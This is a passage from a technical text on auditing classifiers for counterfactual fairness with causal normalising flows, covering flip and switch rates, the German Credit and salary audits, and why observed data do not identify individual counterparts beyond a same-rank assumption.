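A flow maps continuous numbers to continuous numbers, but many columns in a lending or hiring file contain categories. Javaloy and colleagues code the categories as whole numbers and add random noise between 0 and 1 to each entry. A recorded 2 might become 2.37, and rounding down always recovers the 2. This assumes that each category is the whole-number part of some continuous quantity that satisfies the flow's three conditions.

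The inversion is still exact for 2.37, but the .37 came from the auditor's random-number generator. Another draw would have given a different noise value, so the record itself determines only a range of noise values.

The college in the earlier example records only a pass or a fail, with a pass for scores above 1. In group A = 0, 84% of applicants fail, and in group A = 1, 50% do. An auditor codes a fail as 0 and a pass as 1, adds the random fraction, and trains a flow with uniform noise between 0 and 1. An applicant from group A = 0 who failed can receive any noise value between 0 and 0.84, depending on the fraction drawn. With A set to 1, values below 0.5 correspond to a fail and values above 0.5 to a pass. The counterpart therefore passes with probability (0.84 − 0.5)/0.84, or about 41%.

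If the auditor draws only one fraction per person, this applicant has a 41% chance of passing, and the verdict can change when someone repeats the audit. Averaging over many draws gives a stable probability for each person. Applicants who passed in group A = 0 also pass as members of group A = 1, so only the 84% who failed can flip. Of these, 41% do, which gives a flip rate of 34%, the same as with the full scores. The audit still measures the group's flip rate correctly here, but it no longer identifies which of the failed applicants would have passed.

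Categories without a natural order are harder to handle. If a loan's purpose is coded as 0 for a car, 1 for furniture and 2 for education, the flow treats furniture as lying between the other two. Because the flow preserves a person's position on this scale, changing the coding can change the counterpart it produces from the same records.

Panayiotou and colleagues also tested counterfactuals on random models with only discrete variables. They compared the causal normalising flow with a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in many small steps. With 10 to 15 binary variables, the mean error was 0.52 for the flow and 0.20 for the diffusion model. The errors were 0.43 and 0.19 with 20 to 30 binary variables, and 0.48 and 0.41 with four categories per variable. The flow was 15 to 21 times faster. Some of the error may be unavoidable, because the random models need not meet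 the conditions under which a counterfactual can be determined from data. The test data still resemble what auditors work with, since all seven features that Javaloy and colleagues used in their own fairness audit, on the German Credit loan records, are discrete.

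## Auditing a trained classifier with a flow

An audit uses two separate programs: the classifier f, which someone else has already trained, and a causal normalising flow T, which the auditor fits in order to produce counterparts. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the protected attribute A and a causal graph, and fit T to records of people like those the classifier judges.
2. Run each audited person's record x through T to obtain their noise values.
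3. Change A from a to a′ by replacing A's own noise value, and keep all the other noise values.
4. Run T backwards to generate the counterpart x′.
5. Query the classifier on x and on x′.
6. Summarise how the decisions differ across everyone in the audit.

Steps 2 to 4 are abduction, action and prediction. If T(x) = (u_A, u_rest), where u_rest stands for all the noise values other than A's, then

$$x' = T^{-1}(u_{A}',\, u_{\text{rest}})$$

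If the classifier takes A as an input, the counterpart's record contains the new value a′. If it doesn't, the auditor removes A just before the query but still needs it for step 2, because the noise that produces a given score depends on the group.

### Why the classifier's depth is no obstacle

Step 5 treats the classifier as a function from a record to a decision, so it works the same way for a logistic regression and a hundred-layer network. An audit of 10,000 people takes 20,000 queries and doesn't require the classifier's weights, gradients or training data. The difficult part is producing the counterpart. The classifier will return a decision even for a badly constructed record, and nothing in that decision shows that the record was wrong.

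A method that does need the classifier's internals makes a useful comparison. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, train a second network, h, to guess people's protected status from their features. They then measure how strongly each feature affects h and how strongly it affects the classifier's score F, and add up the products:

$$PS(x) = \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

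The sum is large if the classifier relies on features that also reveal protected status. Computing it requires no counterparts and, once h is trained, no record of anyone's protected status, so a company can monitor every prediction its system makes. But computing the derivatives requires access to the model, which, as Maughan and colleagues acknowledge, rules out journalists and other outsiders. The method can also raise false alarms, because h may pick up correlations that are not causal. An outsider can run a flow audit if they have a causal graph and know each person's protected attribute.

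Speed is one reason to use a flow. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) presents an open-source library that follows much the same procedure with a different kind of fitted causal model. The library takes about ten seconds per person, or one second with parallel computing, so 10,000 people would take nearly three hours even in parallel. The flows in the synthetic benchmarks needed a few microseconds per record.

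An auditor with query access can still make mistakes. Setting A to the value it already has will catch some of them, because the classifier's decisions should not change. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, audited three classifiers by setting the sending country of every bank transaction to the United States. For transactions already sent from the United States, the decision-tree classifier changed no decisions, but the two graph neural networks, which pass information between connected accounts, changed a few. The software had recomputed the mean and spread of each feature on the altered dataset, so unaltered records reached the networks with slightly different values. An auditor should therefore freeze the preprocessing along with the classifier.

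Graph networks also complicate querying a single record, because a prediction about one account depends on its neighbours. Multerer and colleagues changed the country of all the relevant transactions at once, which measures a different effect from changing one customer's country.

### Flip rates, switch rates and averages

Code acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. The signed average difference is the mean of f(x′) − f(x), whereas the flip rate counts changes in both directions alike. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* uses two further measures, which André Carreiro and co-authors proposed:

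- The positive switch rate (PSR) is the share of rejected people whose counterpart the classifier accepts.
- The negative switch rate (NSR) is the share of accepted people whose counterpart it rejects.

If p is the share of people the classifier accepts, the four are related by

$$\text{flip rate} = (1-p)\,\text{PSR} + p\,\text{NSR}, \qquad \text{signed average} = (1-p)\,\text{PSR} - p\,\text{NSR}$$

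The average is misleading because it subtracts losses from gains, so the two can cancel. Suppose the classifier accepts 20 of 100 people. If A were changed, it would accept 10 of those it now rejects and reject 10 of those it now accepts. The signed average is zero, although 20 decisions flip. The switch rates measure gains and losses separately, showing that 12.5% of rejected people (10 of 80) would gain and 50% of accepted people (10 of 20) would lose.

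Gains and losses can cancel even when the classifier always favours the same group. In the college example, changing an applicant's A from 0 to 1 only ever helps, and the reverse only ever hurts. The positive switch rate is 41% for applicants with A = 0, and the negative switch rate is 68% for those with A = 1. But if the groups are equally large and the auditor averages f(x′) − f(x) over everyone, the result is zero. To avoid this, the auditor can report the groups separately or always subtract the decision under A = 0 from the decision under A = 1.

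For classifiers that output a score, the auditor can also measure how much the score changes between the actual and counterfactual records. *FairPFN* (2025) uses the whole distribution of absolute differences between these predictions. A larger change in score does not always change the decision. With a threshold of 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the decision, but a change from 0.10 to 0.40 does not.

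For a random forest that predicts law students' grades from race, gender, GPA and LSAT score, Mahajan reports an average change in prediction of 0.001 and concludes that the model is counterfactually fair. A signed average near zero can't establish that, because increases and decreases can cancel. The figure also conflicts with another in the same analysis, if both describe the same students. The forest's predictions are 0.978 higher on average for White students than for Black students. Because the assumed graph has no common causes of race and the other variables, changing Black students' race to White should raise their average prediction by about that much.

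### The German Credit audit

Javaloy and colleagues tested their causal normalising flow on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers that researchers use to predict who will repay a loan. They treated sex as the protected attribute and fitted the flow to seven features.

The researchers used a grouped graph from earlier work by Silvia Chiappa. It has four blocks: sex; age; credit amount and repayment history; and checking account, savings and housing. The flow had a single spline layer, and they tried only a few settings by hand. They used 80% of the records for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

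They then audited four versions of two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM). The "full" version uses all the features, and the "unaware" version leaves out sex. "Fair x" uses only features that are not descendants of sex, probably just age in this graph. "Fair u" uses the noise values that the flow computes for each person, except the one for sex.

They measure unfairness as a signed average, calculated as the acceptance rate with everyone's sex set to 1 minus the rate with everyone's sex set to 0. The table gives accuracy in per cent and appears to use the same scale for unfairness, so 5.84 would mean 5.84 percentage points.

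| Version | Logistic: accuracy | Logistic: unfairness | SVM: accuracy | SVM: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.00 | 5.84 | 69.50 | 6.65 |
| Unaware | 66.75 | 2.81 | 71.00 | 2.78 |
| Fair x | 54.75 | 0.00 | 59.25 | 0.00 |
| Fair u | 66.50 | 0.00 | 69.75 | 0.00 |

Leaving out sex roughly halves the unfairness but doesn't remove it. The fair-u classifiers are almost as accurate as the full ones, whereas the fair-x ones are 10 to 12 points less accurate.

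About 70% of the borrowers in the public dataset are good risks, so if the test data kept that proportion, a program that approved everyone would be about as accurate as the best of these classifiers. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether fairness reduces accuracy.

The unfairness figures for the full and unaware versions are lower bounds on the share of decisions that flip. If the share of people who gain exceeds the share who lose by 5.84 percentage points, at least 5.84% of decisions flip, but the true number could be much higher. Javaloy and colleagues define fairness as zero unfairness for every individual, but the average they compute could also be zero because individual gains and losses cancel out.

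### A zero that holds by construction

The same flow supplies the inputs of the fair-u classifiers and generates the counterparts that test them. This guarantees the zeros in the last row. The classifier reads only u_rest, which the audit leaves unchanged when it builds the counterpart. When the classifier needs the counterpart's noise values, it gets

$$T(x') = T\big(T^{-1}(u_A',\, u_{\text{rest}})\big) = (u_A',\, u_{\text{rest}})$$

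So the classifier receives the same u_rest as before and makes the same decision. This argument relies only on T being invertible, so it would also hold for a flow that was badly fitted, untrained, or given the wrong causal graph.

The college example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose a poorly fitted flow computes the noise as x − 0.4a instead of x − a, and the college accepts everyone whose computed noise exceeds 0.8. An applicant with A = 0 and a score of 0.5 has a computed noise of 0.5. The flow gives them a counterpart with a score of 0.9, whose computed noise is also 0.5, so the college rejects both. Every applicant has the same computed noise as the counterpart the flow gives them, so the audit measures a flip rate of zero. But this applicant's true counterpart scores 1.5 and has a computed noise of 1.1, so the college accepts them. With the true equation, the decision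 flips for the 21% of applicants whose real noise lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

The zeros for fair x also follow from the set-up, since the graph stops the flow from changing anything that is not a descendant of sex, so they are only as reliable as the graph. The audit could have found the full and unaware versions fair or unfair, so their figures are real findings, provided the flow's counterparts are right.

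An auditor can test a fair-u classifier with a second flow, fitted separately to other records. Decisions that flip under the second flow but not the first reveal errors in estimation, but not errors in assumptions that both flows share. Javaloy and colleagues also compared the data their flow generated for a fixed sex with the real distribution and found a close match. Sex has no causes in their graph, so setting everyone to one sex should produce the same distribution as the real data for that sex. This comparison checks whether the flow reproduces the distribution of each group, but not whether it pairs any particular woman with the right male counterpart.

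### A neural network that predicts salaries

Parafita and Vitrià audited a neural network in an earlier paper, *Deep Causal Graphs for Causal Inference, Black-Box Explainability and Fairness* (2021). They generated records for 6,479 fictional workers in which gender affects both the choice of field and promotion to senior posts. They also added a hidden factor linking gender and age, to imitate the effect of parents, mostly mothers, leaving work to look after children. They fitted a causal model with a flow for each continuous variable, and separately trained a multi-layer network to predict salaries.

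The network's predictions were $4,878 higher on average for men than for women. Setting everyone's gender to male and then to female gave a smaller average difference, $3,549, because part of the raw gap came from the link between gender and age. The average unsigned change was $3,883. If both figures describe the same predictions, about 96% of the total change was in the same direction. The change for one woman was much larger than average, with a prediction of $34,551 for her and $43,077 for her male counterpart.

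They then retrained the network with a penalty on the squared difference between the predictions for each person and their counterpart. The average unsigned change fell from $3,883 to $234, and the two predictions for the same woman became $38,960 and $39,379. The network also explained less of the variation in salary, with R² falling from 98% to 68%. Parafita and Vitrià argue that R² may be the wrong measure here because the original salaries contain the bias, and that the order of salaries within each gender matters more. The rank correlation with the original salaries fell only from 99% to about 90%.

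The $234 is less circular than the zero for fair u, because the penalty encourages similar predictions for a person and their counterpart but doesn't guarantee them. However, a network that learns to give similar predictions for a person and the counterpart generated by one model could give a different prediction for the true counterpart. Comparing predictions for people and their true counterparts, which are available in synthetic data, would be a stronger test.

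The study also gives a reason not to reduce a counterpart to a single number. When Parafita and Vitrià specified only that a woman was 30 and earned $30,000, the distribution of her salary as a man had two peaks. The average lay between them, at a salary she would have been unlikely to earn as a man.

### Loan terms

Banks decide the size and length of a loan as well as whether to approve it. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal normalising flow to estimate what terms borrowers would have received had their sex been different. Its causal graph has four blocks: sex, the applicant's other characteristics, the loan terms, and the outcome.

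They compute the total effect by changing sex and letting the applicant's characteristics change with it, and the direct effect by changing sex but holding the characteristics at their recorded values. The direct effect takes two interventions in causal order. They first change sex, then find the noise values that would produce the recorded characteristics in the other group, and finally run the flow backwards. The table shows the median changes for women if the banks had treated them as men.

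| Dataset and loan term | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages, amount | +$29,460 | +$6,650 |
| Texas mortgages, amount | +$19,430 | +$2,670 |
| Home Credit, amount (rupees) | +7,886 | −817 |
| Home Credit, annuity (rupees) | +1,008 | +716 |
| German Credit, amount (marks) | +253 | +165 |
| German Credit, duration (months) | +1.29 | +0.46 |

Women would have received larger loans in every dataset had they been men. For the mortgages, most of the difference comes through characteristics such as income, whereas in German Credit most of the difference in loan amount is direct. In Home Credit, the direct effect of being treated as a man is a smaller loan with a higher annuity, which suggests that the lender's direct treatment of women was more favourable. Majumdar and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, but the signs of their results imply this reading.

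A larger loan can leave the borrower worse off. In German Credit, if men had received the terms they would have been given as women, 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid, and 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the generous terms harmed some men. The 8% is at most 24 people, since only 300 borrowers in the dataset are bad risks.

This study examines banks' past behaviour and has no trained classifier to query. The flow has to supply the bank's rule for setting terms and the borrower's response to them, as well as the counterpart, which adds sources of error. However, a bank could test the flow's repayment predictions by offering the altered terms to a small group of borrowers, which is possible because the bank controls its loan terms but cannot change a borrower's sex.

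### Few audits of deep networks on real decisions

Published audits that use a flow to test a deep classifier on real decisions are hard to find. The German Credit classifiers are shallow, the salary data are synthetic, and the loan-terms study does not test a classifier.

The money-laundering audit by Multerer and colleagues tests deep networks, but on about five million simulated transactions and without a flow. They expected an account's country to affect how much the account is used, so they fitted a regression to predict that activity from the country and other features. To build a counterpart, they replaced the account's activity with the regression's prediction for the new country. This skips abduction and discards whatever is unusual about the account's activity. In the college example, a regression of score on group would predict a score of 1 for every counterpart with A = 1, so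 applicants who scored 0.5 and −1 would both get 1 instead of 1.5 and 0. A flow would preserve the difference between them.

Their flip rates were 0.15% for the decision trees and 0.21% and 0.14% for the two graph networks. These rates are all higher than the share of transactions that involve laundering, which is only about 0.1%. Given that share, the precision and recall of the network with the 0.21% flip rate imply that it flags about 0.12% of transactions, so its flipped decisions outnumber its flags. Switch rates would have made this clear. The direct effect of country on this network's flagging rate, relative to the rate for the United States, ranged from −79% to +590%, with a median of −14%. The country names are labels on simulated accounts, so these figures don't describe real countries.

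Two other recent audits do not use a causal model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) neutralises features that stand in for a protected attribute and measures the change in the hiring system's output, which requires only query access. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) compares credit applicants with financially similar people from the other group, and explicitly makes no claim of causal validity. Both are easier to carry out than a flow audit, but neither works out how the applicant's own features would have differed under a different protected attribute.

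### Sampling error, flow error and sensitive classifiers

The fewer people an audit covers, the less certain its flip rate is. If the true rate is 34%, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points with 100 people and 1.5 with 1,000. Finding no flips among 100 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Switch rates are even less certain, because each uses only the accepted or only the rejected people. In the German Credit audit, sampling 100 test borrowers would by itself give the logistic regression's 5.84 a standard error of about 2.3 points. The reported standard deviation across runs was 2.93.

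Auditing more people does not correct an error in the flow. If the college's flow estimates the difference between the groups as 1.1 instead of 1, every counterpart of an applicant with A = 0 scores 0.1 too high. The auditor then measures a flip rate of 38% for this group instead of 34%, however many applicants are checked. With 100 training records per group, error in fitting the flow gives this flip rate a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which falls to 0.6 with 10,000 records per group. For a real dataset, the auditor can estimate this standard error by refitting the flow to resampled records and repeating the audit each time.

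Some models have to estimate a person's noise, and *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) notes that errors in this estimate can make counterfactuals inconsistent with the causal graph. A flow avoids this error because it can be inverted exactly. But on continuous data, exact inversion also means that even a badly fitted flow will return the original record when A is set to its existing value, so this check doesn't test the flow.

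Small errors in counterparts can make a fair classifier look unfair. Suppose the college accepts applicants whose true noise exceeds 0, which is counterfactually fair, but the flow's counterparts contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 3% of decisions will then flip, all because of these errors. Half the flips go each way, so the signed average stays near zero and is the better measure here. An auditor who reports both the flip rate and the signed average can see whether the flips favour one group.

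Errors in the counterpart matter more when the classifier is more sensitive. If a change of size d in the features can change the score by at most Ld, an error of size ε in the counterpart can move its score by at most Lε. The error cannot change the decision if the counterpart's score is further than Lε from the threshold. If L is large, few decisions may meet this condition.

In one of its synthetic experiments, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* generated many counterparts for each person by varying the causal graph and the training sample. The counterparts' features varied by only about 0.05 standard deviations, but the effect on scores was several times larger for a random forest than for a logistic regression. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical variation in scores, calculated from their average variances, was about 0.02 for the logistic regression, 0.08 for gradient-boosted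 trees and 0.14 for the random forest. The experiment did not include a deep network, but an auditor can test one by adding random errors of the expected size to people's actual records and measuring the share of decisions that flip. If that share is close to the audit's flip rate, the audit's flips may be due to errors in the counterparts rather than the protected attribute.

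## Why the same data allow different counterfactuals

More records and a better-fitted flow would reduce the errors described so far, but neither would show which score in one group corresponds to which score in the other. An audit requires this correspondence, and any dataset gives only the distribution of scores in each group.

### One score per person

Suppose every applicant to the college has two potential scores: X₀, the score they would get as a member of group A = 0, and X₁, the score they would get as a member of group A = 1. For the applicant with A = 0 who scored 0.5, X₀ is 0.5 and X₁ is the unknown score of the counterpart. The difficulty follows in four steps:

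1. Each applicant belongs to one group, so their record contains X₀ or X₁ but never both.
2. If no hidden factor affects both group membership and scores, the records of group A = 0 give the distribution of X₀ over all applicants, and those of group A = 1 give the distribution of X₁.
3. Finding the counterpart takes more than these two distributions. We need the distribution of X₁ among people whose X₀ is 0.5, which means knowing how the two scores vary together.
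4. Many joint distributions have the same X₀ and X₁ distributions, because high values of X₀ can go with high values of X₁, with low ones, or with any at random.

The data therefore do not identify the counterpart, and an experiment would not identify it either. If a researcher could randomly assign applicants to groups, step 2 would hold without any assumption about hidden factors, but each applicant would still take the test as a member of only one group.

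In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2000) made this an argument against counterfactuals in general. He objected that nobody can check modelling assumptions about them empirically, even though the conclusions may be sensitive to those assumptions. Kusner and colleagues conceded the point when they proposed counterfactual fairness. They wrote that structural equations are in general "unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is ...", and that modellers should treat whatever they cannot test as provisional conjecture.

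### The college example with a free correlation

A counterexample by Silva carries over to the college. Give each applicant two standard normal noise terms, U₀ and U₁, with correlation r:

$$X = U_0 \ \text{ if } A = 0, \qquad X = 1 + U_1 \ \text{ if } A = 1$$

When r = 1, the two noise terms are equal and the model reduces to X = A + U. For any other r, scores still have variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 in group A = 0 and mean 1 in group A = 1. Each score involves only one of the noise terms, so r has no effect on the data.

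The value of r does affect the counterpart. Our applicant has U₀ = 0.5, so U₁ is normal with mean 0.5r and variance 1 − r². The college accepts the counterpart if U₁ exceeds 0. With r = 0.8, for instance, U₁ has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.6, so the probability of acceptance is 0.75.

| Correlation r | Probability that the college accepts this applicant's counterpart | Flip rate over all applicants |
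|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 35% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| −1 | 0 | 66% |

All four models fit the data equally well. A one-variable flow returns r = 1 whichever of them is true, because it computes a single noise value per person and the score rises with that value in both groups. The flow therefore maps an applicant at the 69th percentile of one group to the 69th percentile of the other. This counterfactual is correct under the same-rank assumption, but that assumption comes from the flow's structure rather than from the records.

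The classifier looks unfair in every row. It accepts 16% of one group and 50% of the other, so at least 34% of decisions must flip however we pair the scores. The flow's flip rate of 34% is therefore the lowest the data allow. The data don't determine how many decisions flip beyond that minimum, or whether this applicant's decision flips.

Recording more about each person can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the college also had a measure of aptitude that group membership doesn't affect, and that this measure explained three-quarters of the variance in scores, with the same effect in both groups. Only the remaining quarter could then be paired in different ways, so r would lie between 0.5 and 1. The data would fix r exactly only if the recorded features explained the scores completely.

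### Two functions with the same output

The correlation example uses two noise terms, but the problem also arises with one. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, start with a cause T that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and noise U spread evenly between 0 and 1. They compare two equations for the effect Y:

- Y = U when T = 1, and Y = U − 1 when T = 0
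- Y = U when T = 1, and Y = −U when T = 0

When T = 0, the equations Y = U − 1 and Y = −U both spread Y evenly between −1 and 0, so they produce identical data. For a person with T = 0 and Y = −0.3, the equation Y = U − 1 gives U = 0.7, so the counterpart with T = 1 has Y = 0.7. The equation Y = −U gives U = 0.3, so the counterpart has Y = 0.3.

Both models have the same known graph, independent noise and invertible equations, but U − 1 rises with the noise while −U falls with it. A flow trained on data from the −U model would fit perfectly and still put the counterpart at 0.7, because each of the flow's functions is increasing by design.

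Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also give a general recipe for variables with two or more noise terms. They draw the terms independently from a standard normal distribution and rotate them for some values of the causes but not others. The cloud of noise points is round, so rotating it leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, but each person's noise now leads to a different counterpart. The college example is a rotation of this kind, by an angle whose cosine is the correlation r, so r = 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees.

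The gap between possible counterparts can be large even when a randomised trial has settled the average effect. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a drug trial in which a patient, Alice, takes a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5. The average score is 7.8 at that dose and 9.7 at a dose of 6. De Lara's equations give three different answers for Alice at the higher dose:

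- If patients keep their rank, Alice scores 6.9.
- If the ranks reverse, Alice scores 12.6.
- If the noise at the two doses has a correlation of 0.61, Alice's score is uncertain, with a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

The higher dose raises the average by 1.9 in all three models. It harms nobody when ranks are preserved, but about one patient in six when they are reversed.

De Lara also warns that changing a model's coefficients may leave the pairing unchanged. Any model that adds noise to a function of the causes preserves ranks, so an auditor who gets similar counterparts from ten such models has not tested the pairing. De Lara proposes estimating each group's distribution from data and then choosing the pairing openly, as a separate step.

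### Yes-or-no features

With a binary feature, we can list every possibility. Let X record whether an applicant has some qualification, with P(X = 1) equal to 0.3 in group A = 0 and 0.5 in group A = 1. Each applicant is one of four types: they would have the qualification in both groups, only in group 0, only in group 1, or in neither. The table shows three mixtures of these types that produce the same data.

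| Type of applicant | Most overlap | Independent | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 in both groups | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| X = 1 only if A = 1 | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| X = 1 only if A = 0 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| X = 0 in both groups | 50% | 35% | 20% |

A person with A = 0 and X = 0 is among the 70% of group A = 0 who lack the qualification. Their counterpart has X = 1 if they are in the second row. The probability of this is 20/70, or 2/7, with the most overlap and 50/70, or 5/7, with the least, and any value in between is also possible. A flow that adds random fractions to the categories would give 2/7 because it preserves ranks.

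These limits follow from a formula by Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*. Write p₀ and p₁ for the probabilities of X = 1 in the two groups. The probability that a person with A = 0 and X = 0 has a counterpart with X = 1 then lies between

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0}$$

Tian and Pearl prove that tightening these limits requires stronger assumptions. An auditor can report the range between the limits instead of a single number. This approach is called partial identification, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies it to fairness.

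### Is the criterion basically demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates in each group. They support this with two theorems, one for each direction. If the equivalence held, auditors would not need to pair individuals with counterparts.

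Counterfactual fairness implies parity if the noise is independent of A. A counterfactually fair classifier accepts the members of group A = 0 at the same rate as their counterfactual counterparts with A = 1. Under this condition, these counterparts have the same distribution of features as the real members of group A = 1, so the classifier accepts that group at the same rate too. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of university admissions without hidden common causes.

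Auditors can use this direction as a test that doesn't depend on the pairing, because under these conditions a classifier with unequal acceptance rates can't be counterfactually fair. Silva accepts the implication for the basic criterion but points out that it can fail when a predictor uses variables that come before A in the causal graph. If the mother's race is not protected, for example, a predictor based on it can be counterfactually fair and still accept racial groups at different rates.

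The dispute is about whether parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the person's background factor, û. Parity makes û independent of A, as a background factor should be. They then define a new predictor that returns û. Changing A doesn't change û, so the prediction stays the same and the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

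A strange admission rule shows how little this establishes. Suppose the college accepts applicants from group A = 0 who score above 0 and those from group A = 1 who score below 1. The rule satisfies parity because it accepts half of each group, even though it favours high scores in one and low scores in the other. Under X = A + U, every applicant's counterpart gets the opposite decision. Among the models with correlation r, the rule is counterfactually fair only if r = −1, which means that the best scorers in one group would have been the worst in the other.

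Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their theorem lets them "build a causal model of [their] choice", and they cite a 2022 result by Nilforoshan and co-authors that the theorem's implication can fail once the causal model is specified. The theorem therefore shows that the predictor is fair under some causal model, whereas an audit is meant to determine whether it is fair under the model that describes the applicants.

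Silva's 2024 rebuttal identifies the error as treating a mathematical construct as a real background factor. The proof doesn't show that a person would keep the same û in the other group. Silva's counterexample standardises each score within its group, which for the college gives X − A. This quantity has the same distribution in both groups for every r, and a rule that accepts when it exceeds 0 takes half of each group. But the rule's flip rate changes with r, from 0% at r = 1 to 20% at r = 0.8, 50% at r = 0 and 100% at r = −1.

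Silva argues that parity leads to counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions. If we assume X = A + U and consider only linear predictors, any predictor independent of A must be a function of U, and is therefore fair. But this result depends on assuming that both groups share a single noise term, and no experiment can distinguish that model from one with a separate noise term for each group.

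Fawkes and Evans (2023) reached a similar conclusion earlier in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. Their formula for binary decisions implies that if a classifier accepts 30% of each group, its flip rate could be anything from zero to 60%. They also prove that models with a flip rate of exactly zero have measure zero among the discrete causal models consistent with parity, so a model drawn at random would almost never be one of them. This shows that parity is poor evidence of counterfactual fairness, though the result is less informative about a predictor that someone has deliberately built from a correct causal model.

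Rosenblatt and Witter's experiment on the law-school data also weakens the case for equivalence. They compared a predictor based on inferred knowledge, K, with two that adjust ordinary predictions so that every group has the same distribution. All three passed a parity test and had similar errors (0.936, 0.919 and 0.921). The two adjusted predictors ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men in the same order, but the K predictor ranked them very differently. Silva attributes unstable rankings in this dataset partly to noise, but parity constrains only the distribution of predictions in each group, not which member gets which prediction.

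Silva's rebuttal is the stronger argument, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites the equivalence claim as an established result and rejects counterfactual fairness partly because of it.

### What held-out data can test

Researchers usually judge a flow by the probability it gives to held-out records, which are records not used to train it. For the college, a held-out record consists of a group and a score, and its probability is the same for every r. A flow that assumes r = 1 therefore does equally well on held-out data whether the true r is 1 or −1, so even a perfect fit to a million held-out applicants is no evidence that their counterparts are right.

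Held-out data can expose other mistakes. The 2017 "Fair Add" model assumes that its LSAT residuals are independent of race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter tested this assumption in their own version of the model and found it was wrong, because the residuals differed between groups (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸).

If a flow has the right distribution for each group and there are no hidden common causes, an auditor can trust its signed averages for each group. The unfairness figures for the full and unaware German Credit classifiers are signed averages, so they don't depend on the pairing. Flip rates and switch rates do depend on it, and so does any claim about an individual, such as the $43,077 salary prediction for one woman's male counterpart.

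Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest measuring how much the pairing matters by training a second model that fits the data as well as the first but whose counterfactuals differ from the first model's as much as possible. In their test on synthetic data, with two noise terms for a two-dimensional outcome, the fit stayed good until the mean squared difference between the two models' counterfactuals was about as large as the mean squared effect of changing the cause.

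They repeated the exercise with a flow that predicts the brightness of a handwritten digit from its thickness, using synthetic data with a single noise term. Any pressure towards different counterparts immediately made the fit worse, which they take as confirmation that the data identify the counterparts. But both flows had the same functional form, in which brightness always increases with its noise term, so the second flow could not represent a different pairing. An auditor who considers only flows of this kind will get the same counterparts from all of them, even if those counterparts are wrong.

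## The assumption that a person keeps their rank

Many pairings fit the data, and a flow uses the one in which everybody keeps their rank. Under this same-rank assumption, an applicant at the 70th percentile of scores in group A = 0 would have been at the 70th percentile of group A = 1 had they belonged to it. Every counterpart a flow produces relies on this assumption.

### The theorem for one variable

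Let X = f(a, U) be the structural equation of a continuous feature X, where a is the person's group and U is the noise. The same-rank assumption requires f(a, U) to be strictly increasing in U for every a, or strictly decreasing in U for every a. The two cases are equivalent because replacing U with −U turns one into the other. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) prove in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* that the data determine every counterpart if this assumption holds and U is independent of the causes of X.

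The proof follows a person's rank through abduction, action and prediction. Let Fₐ(x) be the share of group a with a score of x or less.

1. Scores rise with noise within group a, so a person's rank by score, Fₐ(x), is also their rank by noise.
2. Noise has the same distribution in both groups, so the person's noise would have the same rank in group a′.
3. Scores rise with noise in group a′ too, so the counterpart's score has that rank among the scores of group a′.

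The counterpart's score is therefore

$$x' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side contains only the two groups' score distributions, so any two models that fit the data and meet the conditions give the same x′. The college applicant with A = 0 and a score of 0.5 has a rank of 69%, and the counterpart's score is 1.5, as before.

Additive-noise models are a special case. If X = g(a) + U, then X rises by one unit whenever U does, in every group, and the formula reduces to x′ = x + g(a′) − g(a), which shifts everyone's score by the same amount. The location-scale model, X = l(a) + s(a)U with s(a) positive, is another special case. In this model, each person stays the same number of standard deviations above or below the group mean.

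These special cases restrict the data as well as the counterparts. Additive noise implies that the groups' score distributions have the same shape and spread, which an auditor can check. The same-rank assumption alone does not restrict the groups' distributions of a single feature. An auditor can reproduce any two continuous distributions by drawing U uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting X to the value at rank U in the person's group. This model keeps everyone's rank, so no set of scores could count against the assumption.

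*Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) states the assumption directly in terms of ranks and shows that this version is slightly weaker than the usual conditions on the noise.

### Quantile matching and optimal transport

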